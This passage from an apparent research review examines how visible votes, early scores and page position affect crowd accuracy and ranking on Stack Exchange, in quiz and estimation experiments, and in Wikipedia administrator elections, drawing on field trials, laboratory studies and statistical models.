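Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of the effect could have come from answers. In this group, upvotes made people 2.7 points more likely to ask another question. For answers to account for all of that, each extra answer would have had to make its recipient about 34 points more likely to ask again (2.7 divided by 7.9). Among people who received no planted upvote, those who got an answer were only about 7 points more likely to ask again. On that basis, answers can explain at most a fifth of the effect on asking.

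The same calculation gives a different result for answering other people's questions. To explain the whole effect, each extra answer would have had to make its recipient 29 points more likely to answer someone else's question. Among people without a planted upvote, those who received an answer were 19 points more likely to do so. Answers could therefore explain up to about 65% of the effect, with a margin of error from 31% to 98%. Both limits assume that the comparison among people without a planted upvote doesn't understate the effect of an answer. It probably overstates it, since people who get answers may be keener users to begin with.

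The trial's main weakness is that many questions disappeared before the researchers could follow them up, mostly because someone had deleted them. The researchers lost 32.8% of questions without a planted upvote, 31.5% of those with one and 28.5% of those with two. Unanswered questions are more likely to disappear, and upvotes help questions get answers, so the planted upvotes may have affected which people stayed in the sample.

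Wachs and colleagues calculated a worst case for these uneven losses. They removed 3.9% of the people who had received upvotes, enough to make the losses equal, and assumed that everyone they removed had been active. The effects on asking and answering then fell to −1.3 and −1.2 points. Uneven losses could therefore in principle explain the headline increases of 6.3% and 12.9%, which combine the groups with one and two upvotes. The evidence is firmer for people who received exactly one upvote, because their losses were closer to those of the untouched group. They were 2.5 points more likely to ask again and 2.4 points more likely to answer, and both effects stayed positive in the worst case.

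Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, describes an independent trial on the same site with results in the same direction. It began in August 2023 and involved 12,182 people who had recently answered a question. Half of them received one anonymous upvote three days after posting their answer, unless other users had already voted its score below zero. Jiang cast the votes by hand, between midnight and five in the morning, from accounts that had earned the right to vote by answering programming questions.

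The upvote increased the share of people who wrote another answer within three weeks by about four percentage points from 26.1%, a relative increase of roughly 15%. The gap remained after four months. Visibility is a less likely explanation here, because Stack Overflow's front page listed questions by their latest activity, so an extra vote on an answer would hardly have changed their order. The upvote did not make people more likely to ask questions.

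Two equally good newcomers may therefore end up writing different amounts because a stranger happened to upvote one of them. In Jiang's trial, the quality of later answers stayed about the same. People who received an upvote were also 7.3% more likely than the others to upvote something in the next three weeks, and about 20% more likely to downvote something.

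## Answering in turn or alone: when herding makes the majority wrong

Unlike the experiments with planted votes, experiments with quiz questions can show whether people end up misinformed, because each question has a correct answer. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, ran eight laboratory sessions in which groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each. The questions included which of two lines was longer, which of two paintings was a Van Gogh, and whether the French Revolution began in 1776 or 1789. In one condition, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each option. In the other, they saw no counts.

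On 25 of the questions, most people who answered without seeing vote counts were right. Across the eight sessions, each condition had 200 chances to reach a correct majority on these questions. Frey and van de Rijt's appendix lists 179 correct majorities without counts and 160 with them, so visible votes nearly doubled the failures, from 21 to 40. The groups without counts did better in seven sessions and equally well in the eighth. If the counts made no difference, all seven untied sessions would favour the same condition only about once in 64 tries.

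The other five questions misled most people. The counts seemed to help on these, but with so few questions the difference could still be chance (p = 0.075).

| Laboratory questions | Correct majorities without counts | Correct majorities with counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 that most people got right alone | 179 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| 5 that most people got wrong alone | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| All 30 | 193 of 240 | 183 of 240 |

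Condorcet's theorem explains the reversal. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a large independent majority is almost certain to be wrong. A group therefore has little to lose from herding and may gain if the first few voters happen to be right. In online groups of 100, majorities on such questions were right 9% of the time without counts and 30% of the time with them.

Over all 30 questions, visible votes led to ten fewer correct majorities out of 240, a drop of about four percentage points, compared with almost ten points on the 25 questions alone. The overall figure is a poor guide to the harm on a real website because it depends on how many misleading questions a quiz contains. The figure for the 25 questions slightly overstates the advantage of independent voting, because Frey and van de Rijt sorted the questions by how people did without counts, so a borderline question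 was counted among the 25 if those people happened to do well on it.

### More right answers, fewer right majorities

On the 25 questions, people who saw the counts were individually more accurate than people who didn't, even though their majorities were wrong more often. The cascade model with p = 0.7 shows how both can happen. In 100 separate lines of 100 people who all answer alone, about 70 people in each line are right, so practically all the majorities are right. If people see earlier choices, about 75 lines settle on the right option and 25 on the wrong one, with nearly everyone in a line agreeing. The share of people who are right rises from about 70% to about 75%, but about 25 of the 100 majorities are now wrong.

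*How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* (Yang and Grenier, 2025) gives a smaller example with three groups of three people. When everyone answers alone, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine answers are correct and all three groups have a correct majority. Influence then makes two of the groups unanimously right. In the third, the person who is wrong speaks first and wins over one of the others. Seven people are now right, but one majority is wrong. Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering, because the extra correct votes are in groups that already had a correct majority.

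*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) finds the same ranking in simulated networks, where a majority vote after social influence is still more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than a majority vote without that influence.

Which kind of accuracy matters depends on who uses the answers. Someone who only wants to fix their own computer benefits from seeing what others chose. But a committee that acts on its vote is worse off when members see each other's choices, as is anyone who later treats the vote as a sign of how many people reached the answer independently.

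In theory, people who care only about the group's decision have a reason to ignore earlier votes. One person's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly, and the others' votes then cancel out, leaving that person's own evidence to decide. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which voters ignore earlier votes for this reason, but also models of similar elections in which cascades still form. In Frey and van de Rijt's online groups, people paid only for their own answers followed the counts somewhat less than people with a mixed reward, so selfishness doesn't seem to explain the copying.

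### Early mistakes on easy and hard questions

Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory groups were small, which left few later voters to correct early mistakes. The researchers repeated the experiment online with groups of 15 and of 100. In the larger groups, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no tendency to self-correct. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, goes further, saying that if the first couple of people got a difficult question wrong, the mistaken majority was still there after 100 people had answered.

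People later in the line also relied more on the counts. Raising the visible share of correct answers from 40% to 60% multiplied the next person's odds of being right by about 1.6 among the first 50 people and by about 2.1 among the second 50. That extra trust is misplaced if most of the earlier voters copied one another.

Yang and Grenier's model shows why difficulty matters so much. It gives the next person's chance of being right as

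(1 − w) · I + w · x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Here, I is the chance that the person would be right if they answered alone, x is the share of correct answers they see, and w is the weight they give to other people. The fraction on the right exaggerates whichever side is ahead. For example, if 60% of the visible answers are correct, the fraction equals 69%.

Suppose people give others a weight of 0.75, and a bad start has left only 17% of answers correct. On an easy question, which 80% of people would get right alone, the next person has about a 23% chance of being right. Because that is above 17%, the correct share slowly rises until it reaches about 95%. On a hard question, which 55% would get right alone, the next person has only about a 17% chance, so the correct share stays there and the majority remains wrong. With a better start, the same group would have settled at about 87% correct.

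A question that about half of people get right alone can therefore have two stable outcomes, and groups should end up in two clusters. Yang and Grenier looked for these clusters in questions that 40% to 60% of people got right when answering alone. They found two clusters in all three experiments where people answered in turn and saw earlier answers, but only one when people answered alone.

*Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011) reports one of those three experiments, from Japan. Each of two groups of 52 students answered 120 two-option questions in turn, giving 240 sequences of answers. Every student answered each question alone first, then again after seeing the counts of earlier students' answers.

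In 137 of the lines, at least 55% of students were right alone, so a vote on their first answers would have been right. After students saw the counts, the majority was wrong in 11 of these lines. Nine of the 11 were among the 46 lines in which 55% to 65% had been right alone, and none were among the lines in which at least 75% had been. In another 60 lines, fewer than 45% were right alone, so a vote on first answers would have been wrong. After students saw the counts, the majority was right in 11 of these. Excluding lines in which between 45% and 55% were right alone, herding therefore made as many majorities wrong as it corrected. In an earlier run with 31 students per line, it made six majorities wrong and corrected three.

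These students had all settled on a private answer before they saw any counts, yet they still herded. The counts included only the answers that earlier students gave after seeing counts themselves. So asking people to think for themselves first is not enough to prevent herding if the group then displays and counts only their second answers.

In *Detection of non-self-correcting nature of information cascade*, Mori, Hino and colleagues (2015) measured how long the first person's answer keeps affecting later ones. They compared a later person's chance of being right when the first person was right and when the first person was wrong. In lines that averaged 60 people, the gap faded to nothing on questions that about 70% or 80% of people got right alone. On questions that about 50% or 60% got right alone, they estimate that the gap would level off at 26 to 30 percentage points however long the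 line became. These two estimates are rough because they rest on 38 and 52 lines and extrapolate to longer ones. Even so, on these harder questions, one person with no special knowledge had a large effect on people dozens of places behind.

### Answering alone and then revising

If everybody answers alone, then sees the others' answers and revises, one person's wrong answer can't mislead the group just because it came first. The group starts on the wrong side only if a majority of the initial answers are wrong. With eleven people who are each right 70% of the time, that happens in about 8% of groups, whereas in the cascade model about 25% of lines of people answering in turn settle on the wrong option.

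Revision can still make a group less accurate. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) found that seeing others' answers tends to enlarge the initial majority, whether or not it is right. Revising therefore tends to help on questions that most people get right alone, while answering in turn tends to harm. The opposite tends to be true for misleading questions.

The same paper gives an example in which a group's vote became worse while its average estimate improved. People estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. If the question had been whether the meal had fewer than 600, 74% of the first estimates would have counted as a wrong "yes". After people saw each other's estimates, this rose to 84%. The average estimate rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth but still well below 600. Someone who saw only the votes would have become more confident in the wrong answer, even though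 the rise in the average was a small reason to doubt it.

The benefit of revision on easier questions may not extend to open conversation. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, had small groups judge whether politically relevant statements were true. Communication made groups more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong and less accurate when they were likely to be right. This resembles the pattern for answering in turn. A conversation usually has a first speaker too, though participants can also exchange reasons.

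### Estimates that converge without improving

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied how people revise numerical estimates rather than votes. The estimates of 144 Zurich students grew much less diverse when they saw one another's answers, while the group's error hardly changed. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, and each condition had 24 sets of group answers.

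A short identity connects these quantities, with every error measured as a squared distance:

group's error = average individual error − diversity

The group's error is the squared distance between its average and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 70 and 110. Their average is 90, so the group's error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500, and the diversity is 400. If the two move to 85 and 95, their average stays at 90 and the group's error at 100, but the average individual squared error falls to 125 and the diversity to 25.

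Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that seeing others' answers had improved individual estimates in the Zurich experiment. The students were paid for accuracy, so seeing those answers also raised their earnings. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this but pointed out that, by the identity, individual error has to fall if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same.

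Lorenz and colleagues were concerned about outsiders who rely on the group. In the example above, the truth, 100, lay between the two first estimates, so an outsider who assumed it was between them would have been right. After the two people converge, the truth lies outside their range. The researchers measured this by counting how many of the twelve estimates lay on whichever side of the truth had fewer. This number could range from six, when the truth was in the middle, to zero, when it was outside the range of estimates. Seeing others' answers lowered it by about one.

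Farrell's point stands, because the students' individual estimates improved and the group's average did not get worse. But the estimates became less diverse, so an outsider would have had less warning of how uncertain the answer was. This harm is milder than the one Frey and van de Rijt found, where the group's decision was more often wrong.

The finding also depends on how the researchers calculated the average. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary mean of the students' first guesses to 2,644. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the effect of huge ones, was 132. Across all the questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77.1% of cases. Lorenz and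 colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, because the ordinary mean showed no wisdom-of-crowds effect that social influence could undermine.

In one condition, however, they showed students the ordinary mean, which most people find easier to understand. Most guesses were too low, and the higher mean pulled them up towards the truth, so the group's error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues warn that other questions might behave differently. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) similarly found that both individual and group accuracy improved when people saw estimates higher than their own, but individual accuracy hardly changed when the estimates were lower.

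Lorenz and colleagues removed four estimates as "fun moves". In some of these, a student had entered an absurdly large number to see how much it would raise the group's average.

### A student forum where visible votes seemed to help

Quiz answers and estimates are simpler than forum posts, which can be useful in different ways. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, judged posts by how much readers learned from them. They hired 1,211 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and created two five-lesson courses, one on programming and one on art styles.

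In each course, ten people answered the questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then upvoted the explanations they found good. Three groups per course saw the running vote counts, with the most upvoted explanations at the top, while a fourth saw them in random order without counts. For each group, about 100 new people then studied its two highest-ranked explanations for each lesson and took a test. They also rated their skill from 0 to 4 before and after the course. Other people studied either the explanations that the researchers had graded highest or a random pair.

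People reported learning more from the explanations chosen with visible votes than from those chosen independently (p ≈ 0.0005), at random (p ≈ 0.002) or by the researchers (p ≈ 0.04). Only the first difference remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons Celis and colleagues made. Average test scores were also highest for the explanations chosen with visible votes, but not significantly higher than for those chosen independently.

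Self-reported learning is weaker evidence than a test score. People gave both skill ratings at the end of the course, so they gave the "before" rating from memory. The "after" ratings correlated better with test scores (0.31) than the "before" ratings did (0.12), but neither correlation is strong. Random assignment makes it unlikely that people in one condition rated themselves more generously by nature, but it can't rule out that some explanations made people feel they understood more than they did.

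Three professors who took no part in the experiment also graded the explanations. They gave clearly higher marks to the explanations chosen by the researchers than to those chosen with visible votes. Explanations chosen by independent voters also scored slightly higher than those chosen with visible votes, but the difference wasn't significant. Students, however, reported learning more from the explanations chosen with visible votes.

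One possible reason for the students' result is that visible votes focused attention on fewer explanations. Suppose each of the 25 voters reads only three of the ten explanations. If the explanations appear in random order, each gets about 7.5 readers. If 80% of readers upvote the best one and 50% upvote any other, the best gets six votes on average and each of the others gets 3.75. One of the other nine will often match or beat the best by chance. If everyone reads the same three and the best is among them, it gets 20 votes on average and the other two get 12.5 each, so luck matters much less. But early votes may have pushed the best explanation too far down the page to be one of those three.

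The art course fits this account, because votes were much more concentrated when people could see the counts. In the programming course, which had few good explanations, both methods chose similar ones and the test scores were closer. However, concentrated votes show only that people agreed more, not that their choices were better. Celis and colleagues also changed the page order and the visibility of the counts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

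If focused attention explains the result, the result needn't conflict with the quiz experiments. A person choosing between 1776 and 1789 sees both options immediately, so earlier votes can't help them find a neglected one. Forum readers may never reach the seventh answer, so earlier votes can save them time, as they probably did for Music Lab listeners.

Another possibility is that visible voting selected a better pair of explanations for students. Two excellent explanations that make the same point may teach less than two decent ones that make different points. People who could see the leading explanation could vote for one that added to it, while independent voters had no way to coordinate. Celis and colleagues suggest that choosing a good combination might explain why visible votes did so well against the researchers, who graded each explanation separately. It could also explain the advantage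 over independent votes. The professors also graded explanations one at a time, so their marks can't test this idea.

Differences in ability could also matter. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) finds that voting at once works better when jurors have similar ability, and voting in turn works better when their abilities are very unequal. Voting in turn can let weaker jurors learn from stronger ones, though the risk of herding rises if the strongest go first. Celis and colleagues did not report how much their voters differed in ability.

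The result may also be partly due to chance, because each course had only one group of independent voters. The hundred or so people who studied the explanations that group chose all saw the same two for each lesson. Testing more people would measure more precisely how well those explanations taught, but finding out whether independent voting usually chooses worse explanations would require more groups of voters.

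## Stack Exchange: separating quality from early votes and page position

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow, that list the highest-scoring answers first by default. An upvote raises an answer's displayed score and can move it up the page, and later voters respond to the score and position as well as to the answer's content.

Suppose A and B are equally good answers to the same question, and A is posted an hour before B. Twenty people visit each hour. All of them read the top answer, half also read the second, and 20% of readers upvote what they read. A collects four upvotes before B is posted. B then starts in second place and gains two upvotes an hour, while A gains four. Ten hours later, A has 44 upvotes and B has 20. Four of the 24 upvotes separating them come from A's extra hour, and the other 20 come from its higher position.

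Now suppose that A's higher score also leads more people to upvote it, raising its upvote rate to 25% of readers once B has appeared. A then finishes on 54 points, and ten points of the gap come from social influence. But if A were a better answer that deserved upvotes from 25% of its readers, it would finish on 55. Someone who saw only the final scores could hardly tell these cases apart.

### Changing the order while hiding the scores

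An experiment can isolate the effect of page position by hiding the scores. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, paid people on Mechanical Turk 12 cents each to look through 100 science stories and recommend the important ones. They analysed 1,518 participants, who recommended about nine stories each. Some participants saw the stories in a new random order, and others saw one fixed order or its reverse. The rest saw a list that began with either the most recommended story or the most recently recommended one.

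With the stories in random order, the share of people who recommended each one measured its appeal. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down, while the most appealing stories were about four times as appealing as the least appealing.

Ordering stories by popularity gave early luck a lasting effect, even though nobody could see the vote counts. After about 50 people, the order had almost stopped changing. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice from the same starting order. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, they found no significant correlation between votes in the two runs. Position alone could therefore have produced some of the inequality and unpredictability in the Music Lab's ranked list.

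Random order avoids this problem because every story has the same chance of being near the top, but readers find fewer appealing stories there. In a random list, only about four of the first 20 stories will be among the 20 most appealing, whereas most people who saw popular stories first had at least eight. Visitors who find little of interest at the top of a page may not come back. The experiment couldn't measure how many would leave, because its participants had to stay to be paid.

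Listing the most recently recommended story first was a compromise. A story moved to the top when someone recommended it, then sank as others received votes. The correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 under this order and 0.45 under the fixed order, with popularity order in between. These figures probably understate the true correlations, because the average story received only 19 votes in the random condition, which made its measured appeal imprecise. Most people still saw fewer than eight of the most appealing stories among their first 20.

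A site could also show items to some visitors first, estimate each item's appeal, and then put the best at the top for everyone else. In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) tested a similar idea in a simulated music market. Ranking songs by estimated quality led to more downloads than random order or ranking by past downloads.

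### Adding the scores back

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, repeated the fixed and most-recent orders with vote counts visible. They estimated how many votes each story would get without visible counts by multiplying its appeal by the chance that someone would look at its position. Relative to this estimate, stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The corresponding differences were threefold for appeal and fourfold for position, so Hogg and Lerman conclude that visible counts mattered about half as much as either. The twofold figure is rough because only 165 of about 81,000 story displays were in the group with the highest counts.

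The counts affected votes even after people had opened the full story. People recommended 50% of the stories they opened without counts and 66% with them. The increase also appeared when Hogg and Lerman compared votes on the same story, so it did not come only from people opening better stories. Krumme and colleagues had argued that Music Lab counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they kept them. The results may differ because Music Lab visitors chose songs for themselves, while these participants were recommending stories to others.

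Even so, the counts did not clearly make the votes less accurate. With counts visible, the correlation between votes and appeal went from 0.77 to 0.79 in the most-recent order and from 0.45 to 0.34 in the fixed order, but neither change was statistically significant. People who saw counts also spent about 20% less time on the task. In these experiments, a poor choice of page order reduced accuracy more than visible counts did.

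### Using the timing of an answer

Because outside researchers can't rearrange the pages of a real site, they can instead look for something that already changes an answer's early score for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried this with about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites: English (about the English language), Super User (about computers) and Mathematics.

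Comparing early votes with later votes can't show whether early votes cause later ones, because good answers attract both. One solution is an *instrument*, a variable that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Economists who study whether education raises earnings face the same problem, since able people may both study longer and earn more. Some use the distance between a person's childhood home and the nearest college as an instrument. Living nearby makes college more likely, and if it has no other connection with earnings, the extra earnings of people who grew up near a college must come from education.

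For each question, Dev and colleagues took the moment when its answers had received 5% of their eventual votes. They recorded each answer's score and position at that point, and used the votes that came afterwards as the outcome. Their instruments were the delay between the question and the answer, and whether the answer was the first, second or later to arrive. They then proceeded in two stages:

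1. Predict each answer's early score and position from its timing and its author's reputation.
2. Estimate how later votes depend on these predicted values, again allowing for the author's reputation.

The predictions leave out differences in early score that are unrelated to timing, such as those caused by one answer being clearer than another. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary regression, which uses the actual early scores and positions.

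| Site | Effect of early score: ordinary regression | Effect of early score: instruments | Effect of early position: ordinary regression | Effect of early position: instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

On all three sites, the ordinary regression estimate of the effect of early votes was about twice the instrumental-variable estimate. This would be expected if quality produces many of both the early and late votes. On English and Super User, the ordinary regression underestimated the effect of page position, but on Mathematics it hardly did.

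The position estimates are harder to interpret. Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top, so an advantage for answers higher on the page should give a negative effect. The estimates are positive, which taken literally means that lower answers gained more later votes, but the researchers read them as evidence of an advantage for higher answers and don't explain the sign. They also don't state the units of their estimates, so an effect of 0.44 can't safely be read as 0.44 extra votes for each early vote.

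On the English site, the estimated effect of early score fell from 0.44 to 0.29 when Dev and colleagues moved the cut-off from 5% of the votes to 30%. They take such declines to mean that the first few votes matter most. But a later cut-off leaves fewer votes to influence, 70% of the total instead of 95%, which could explain much of the fall.

The method assumes that an answer's timing affects later votes only through its early score and position. This could fail because experts may answer faster, hasty people may answer worse, and someone who answers third can correct the first two. Allowing for the author's reputation deals with only part of this. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, also object that the method can't separate social influence from position. Both instruments measure how early an answer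 arrived, so they provide little basis for distinguishing the two effects.

*Reputation bias* is the effect of an author's standing on votes for a new answer. Stack Exchange shows each author's reputation score and badges beside their answers. Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered as an instrument for reputation, because answers to popular questions get more votes. They assumed that the popularity of those earlier questions affects votes on a new answer only through the author's reputation.

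On Mathematics, the estimated effect of gold badges was 0.179, compared with 0.113 from ordinary regression. The analysis used logarithms, so 0.179 means an author's first gold badge would raise an answer's score from 3 to about 3.5. The estimates for silver and bronze badges were 0.090 and 0.110. Across the three sites, ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

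These estimates may be too high. Dev and colleagues rejected the number of answers an author had written as an instrument, because practice may make people better at answering. But they measured the popularity of past questions by their total views, votes and comments, which also grows with every answer. Some of the apparent effect of badges could therefore come from experience.

*The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, analysed five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities. As the number of answers to a question grew, votes seemed to depend more on the order of answers on the page. People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, and this difference grew with the number of answers. The study used no instrumental variables or random assignment, so answer quality may explain part of these patterns.

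### Reweighting the votes afterwards

If early votes and position affect voting in a regular way, a model might be able to remove their effects. Lee, Jin and Mimno tried this in 2016 with the Chinese Voting Process, named after a statistical model in which new customers at a restaurant tend to join crowded tables. Their model reconstructs the order in which votes arrived and adjusts its estimate of quality for what each voter could see. An upvote for an answer that everyone already likes counts for less than one that goes against the majority. But according to Liu and colleagues, the model does not use an answer's rank to predict whether a vote will be up or down.

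Their own model, Counterfactual Voting Adjustment, includes both influences. It gives the chance that the next vote on an answer is an upvote as

σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were upvotes, L is its length relative to other answers, and D is its rank, with 1 at the top. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. The weights for earlier votes (λ) and rank (β) are the same throughout a community, but the weight for length (ν) is specific to each question.

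Suppose λ and β are both 1, and two answers of average length (L = 0) have the same quality, 0.5. One is at the top of the page and 90% of its votes so far are upvotes, so its next vote has an 87% chance of being an upvote. The other is in fourth place with evenly split votes, so the chance is 77%. An upvote for the fourth answer is therefore slightly stronger evidence of quality.

Liu and colleagues fit the model by choosing the values of q, λ, ν and β that make the recorded votes most probable, with a penalty for large values. The penalty keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. They leave out the first vote on each answer because there were no earlier votes to influence it. Finally, they rank answers by how each would do, on average, across the range of earlier votes and ranks found in the community, instead of the ones it happened to have.

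In a small test, two answers each received three upvotes, but one was always first and the other always second. The model gave the first a quality of 0.466 and the second 0.486.

The adjustment is valid only if nothing except features visible before reading affects both an answer's earlier votes or rank and its next vote. Length is the only such feature in the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this also assumes quality affects the next vote but not earlier ones. That is implausible, since good answers presumably earned many of their earlier upvotes by being good. The separate term for quality may account for some of this, but the model's estimate of herding could still include agreement that an answer is good.

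The same problem affects their comparison of communities. They measure herding by how much more likely people are to vote with the majority than against it, and find high conformity in mathematical communities. However, mathematicians may agree because a proof is plainly right, without copying anyone. In Dev and colleagues' estimates, early votes had the smallest effect on the Mathematics site.

### Checking the new rankings

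Liu and colleagues first tested the model on artificial votes for answers whose quality they knew. It generally ranked the answers more accurately than the other methods did, but it had an advantage because they had used it to generate the votes. They then applied it to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using data up to October 2022.

For real answers, they used two substitutes for quality: how positive the comments under an answer were, and how helpful GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged the answer to be. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's ratings in five of the communities.

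| Community | Ranking by score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf Meta | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On Politics, excluding ties, the ranking by score agreed with GPT-4o on about 54% of pairs and the new ranking agreed on about 63%. Ranking by the Chinese Voting Process already gave most of that gain. On Code Golf Meta, where users discuss how their site should work, the original scores did best. In 75% of the 120 communities, the new model agreed better with GPT-4o than both alternatives did, and in 74% it agreed better with the comments.

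These figures show how closely the rankings matched other measures, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers moved or how many questions got a new top answer. The changes would also affect a minority of questions, because the study included only those with at least five answers besides any accepted one. The average question on Mathematics had 1.4 answers in Dev and colleagues' data.

The two measures of quality are also less independent than they appear, because GPT-4o rated both the comments and the answer in response to a single prompt, which told it to consider the comments when judging how helpful the answer was. The comments may also reflect herding, since commenters can see the score. Liu and colleagues argue that writing a comment takes more effort than voting and so reflects a more independent opinion, but they had no ratings from people who had not seen the scores. Agreement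 was low for every method, which could mean that either votes or these substitutes are a poor guide to quality.

### Answers that nobody read

The model also corrects only part of position bias. It estimates how rank affects the chance that a vote is an upvote instead of a downvote, but not how rank affects the number of people who see an answer. That second effect is why position mattered in the example of A and B and in Lerman and Hogg's experiments. Stack Exchange's public records show which answers received votes but not who read an answer without voting, so Liu and colleagues had to leave those readers out.

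Suppose the best answer to a question is seventh on the page and nobody has scrolled that far. It has no votes to reweight, and the lack of votes could also mean that a hundred people read it and weren't impressed. Adjusting the recorded votes can't distinguish these cases or supply the missing judgements. To get those judgements, the site would have to put the answer where people will read it, even though some of the answers it promoted this way would be bad.

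## Votes cast in public with reasons: Wikipedia's administrator elections

Wikipedia's volunteer editors choose their administrators by signed votes, usually with a short written reason. Researchers can therefore see how much evidence each voter adds, and whether late voters add less. An upvote on Stack Exchange comes without a reason, so nobody can tell whether the voter checked the answer or went along with its score.

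### A week of signed votes

Administrators can block users, delete pages and restrict who may edit a page. Until 2024, editors could become administrators only through a process called Requests for Adminship. Candidates nominate themselves or accept someone else's nomination, and other editors support them, oppose them or stay neutral. Everyone can read the earlier votes and the reasons given for them. After about a week, a *bureaucrat*, an editor with the power to appoint administrators, reads the discussion and decides whether the candidate has enough support.

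Under the rules for Wikipedia's requests for adminship, the strength of the reasons should decide the result, not a numerical threshold. In practice, most candidates with more than 75% support, not counting neutral votes, pass. Bureaucrats now have discretion over results between 65% and 75%. The range was narrower until editors voted 74 to 30 to widen it during the 2015 reform of administrator elections. In the same debate, one editor wanted to announce new elections after two hours instead of 24, because latecomers would "just pile onto whatever the consensus is already".

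Supporters have traditionally been less obliged to explain their votes than opponents, and other editors took a bare "support" as agreement with the nomination. Opponents also face more argument. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010), in *Governance in Social Media*, studied 2,794 elections held between 2004 and 2008 and found that other editors responded to 82% of the oppose votes but only 7% of the support votes. A support vote with little explanation may therefore reflect custom more than carelessness.

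### Measuring the substance of a reason

In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 198,275 votes from 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013. West, Paskov and colleagues (2014) had collected the votes for *Exploiting Social Network Structure for Person-to-Person Sentiment Analysis*. Half of the reasons voters gave were no longer than about 14 words.

Chen and colleagues used word lists and simple rules to rate each reason on five scales:

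- **Valence:** how positive or negative the wording is.
- **Certainty:** confident wording, minus hedges.
- **Specificity:** numbers, links to articles and named Wikipedia processes.
- **Grounding:** links to policies or to particular edits.
- **Deference:** phrases such as "per above" or "per nom" (for the nominator's reasons), bare agreement and one-line votes.

They converted each scale to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them:

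substance = |valence| + certainty + specificity + grounding − deference

The bars around valence denote its absolute value, so strong wording counts equally whether it is positive or negative. Counting emotion as substance is questionable, but the main results were similar when Chen and colleagues left valence out.

Longer reasons have more room for evidence, and people explain opposition differently from support, so the researchers predicted the substance of each reason from its length and from the direction and decisiveness of the vote. *Vote-text divergence* is the predicted substance minus the actual substance. If similar votes usually rate 0.5 and one rates −1, its divergence is 1.5. High divergence means that someone cast a clear vote but gave less substance than the length of their comment suggests.

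| Example of a vote | Refers to others' views? | Gives evidence? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Support, per above." | Yes | No | High |
| "Support; 5 yrs, AfD/CSD backlog work." | No | Yes, five years of work on page deletions | Low |
| "Strong oppose: content creation ≈ 0." | No | Yes | Low |
| "Per X's diff evidence above; support." | Yes | Indirectly, through edits that X linked to | Ambiguous |
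| "Support, no concerns after review." | Weakly | No, though the voter reports having checked | Ambiguous |

The 10% of votes with the highest divergence scored 1.49 standard deviations above average on deferential language. They scored only 0.12 standard deviations below average on grounding, probably because most ordinary votes cite no evidence either. Divergence is therefore better for finding votes that defer to others than for finding votes that lack evidence.

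### Later reasons contain less

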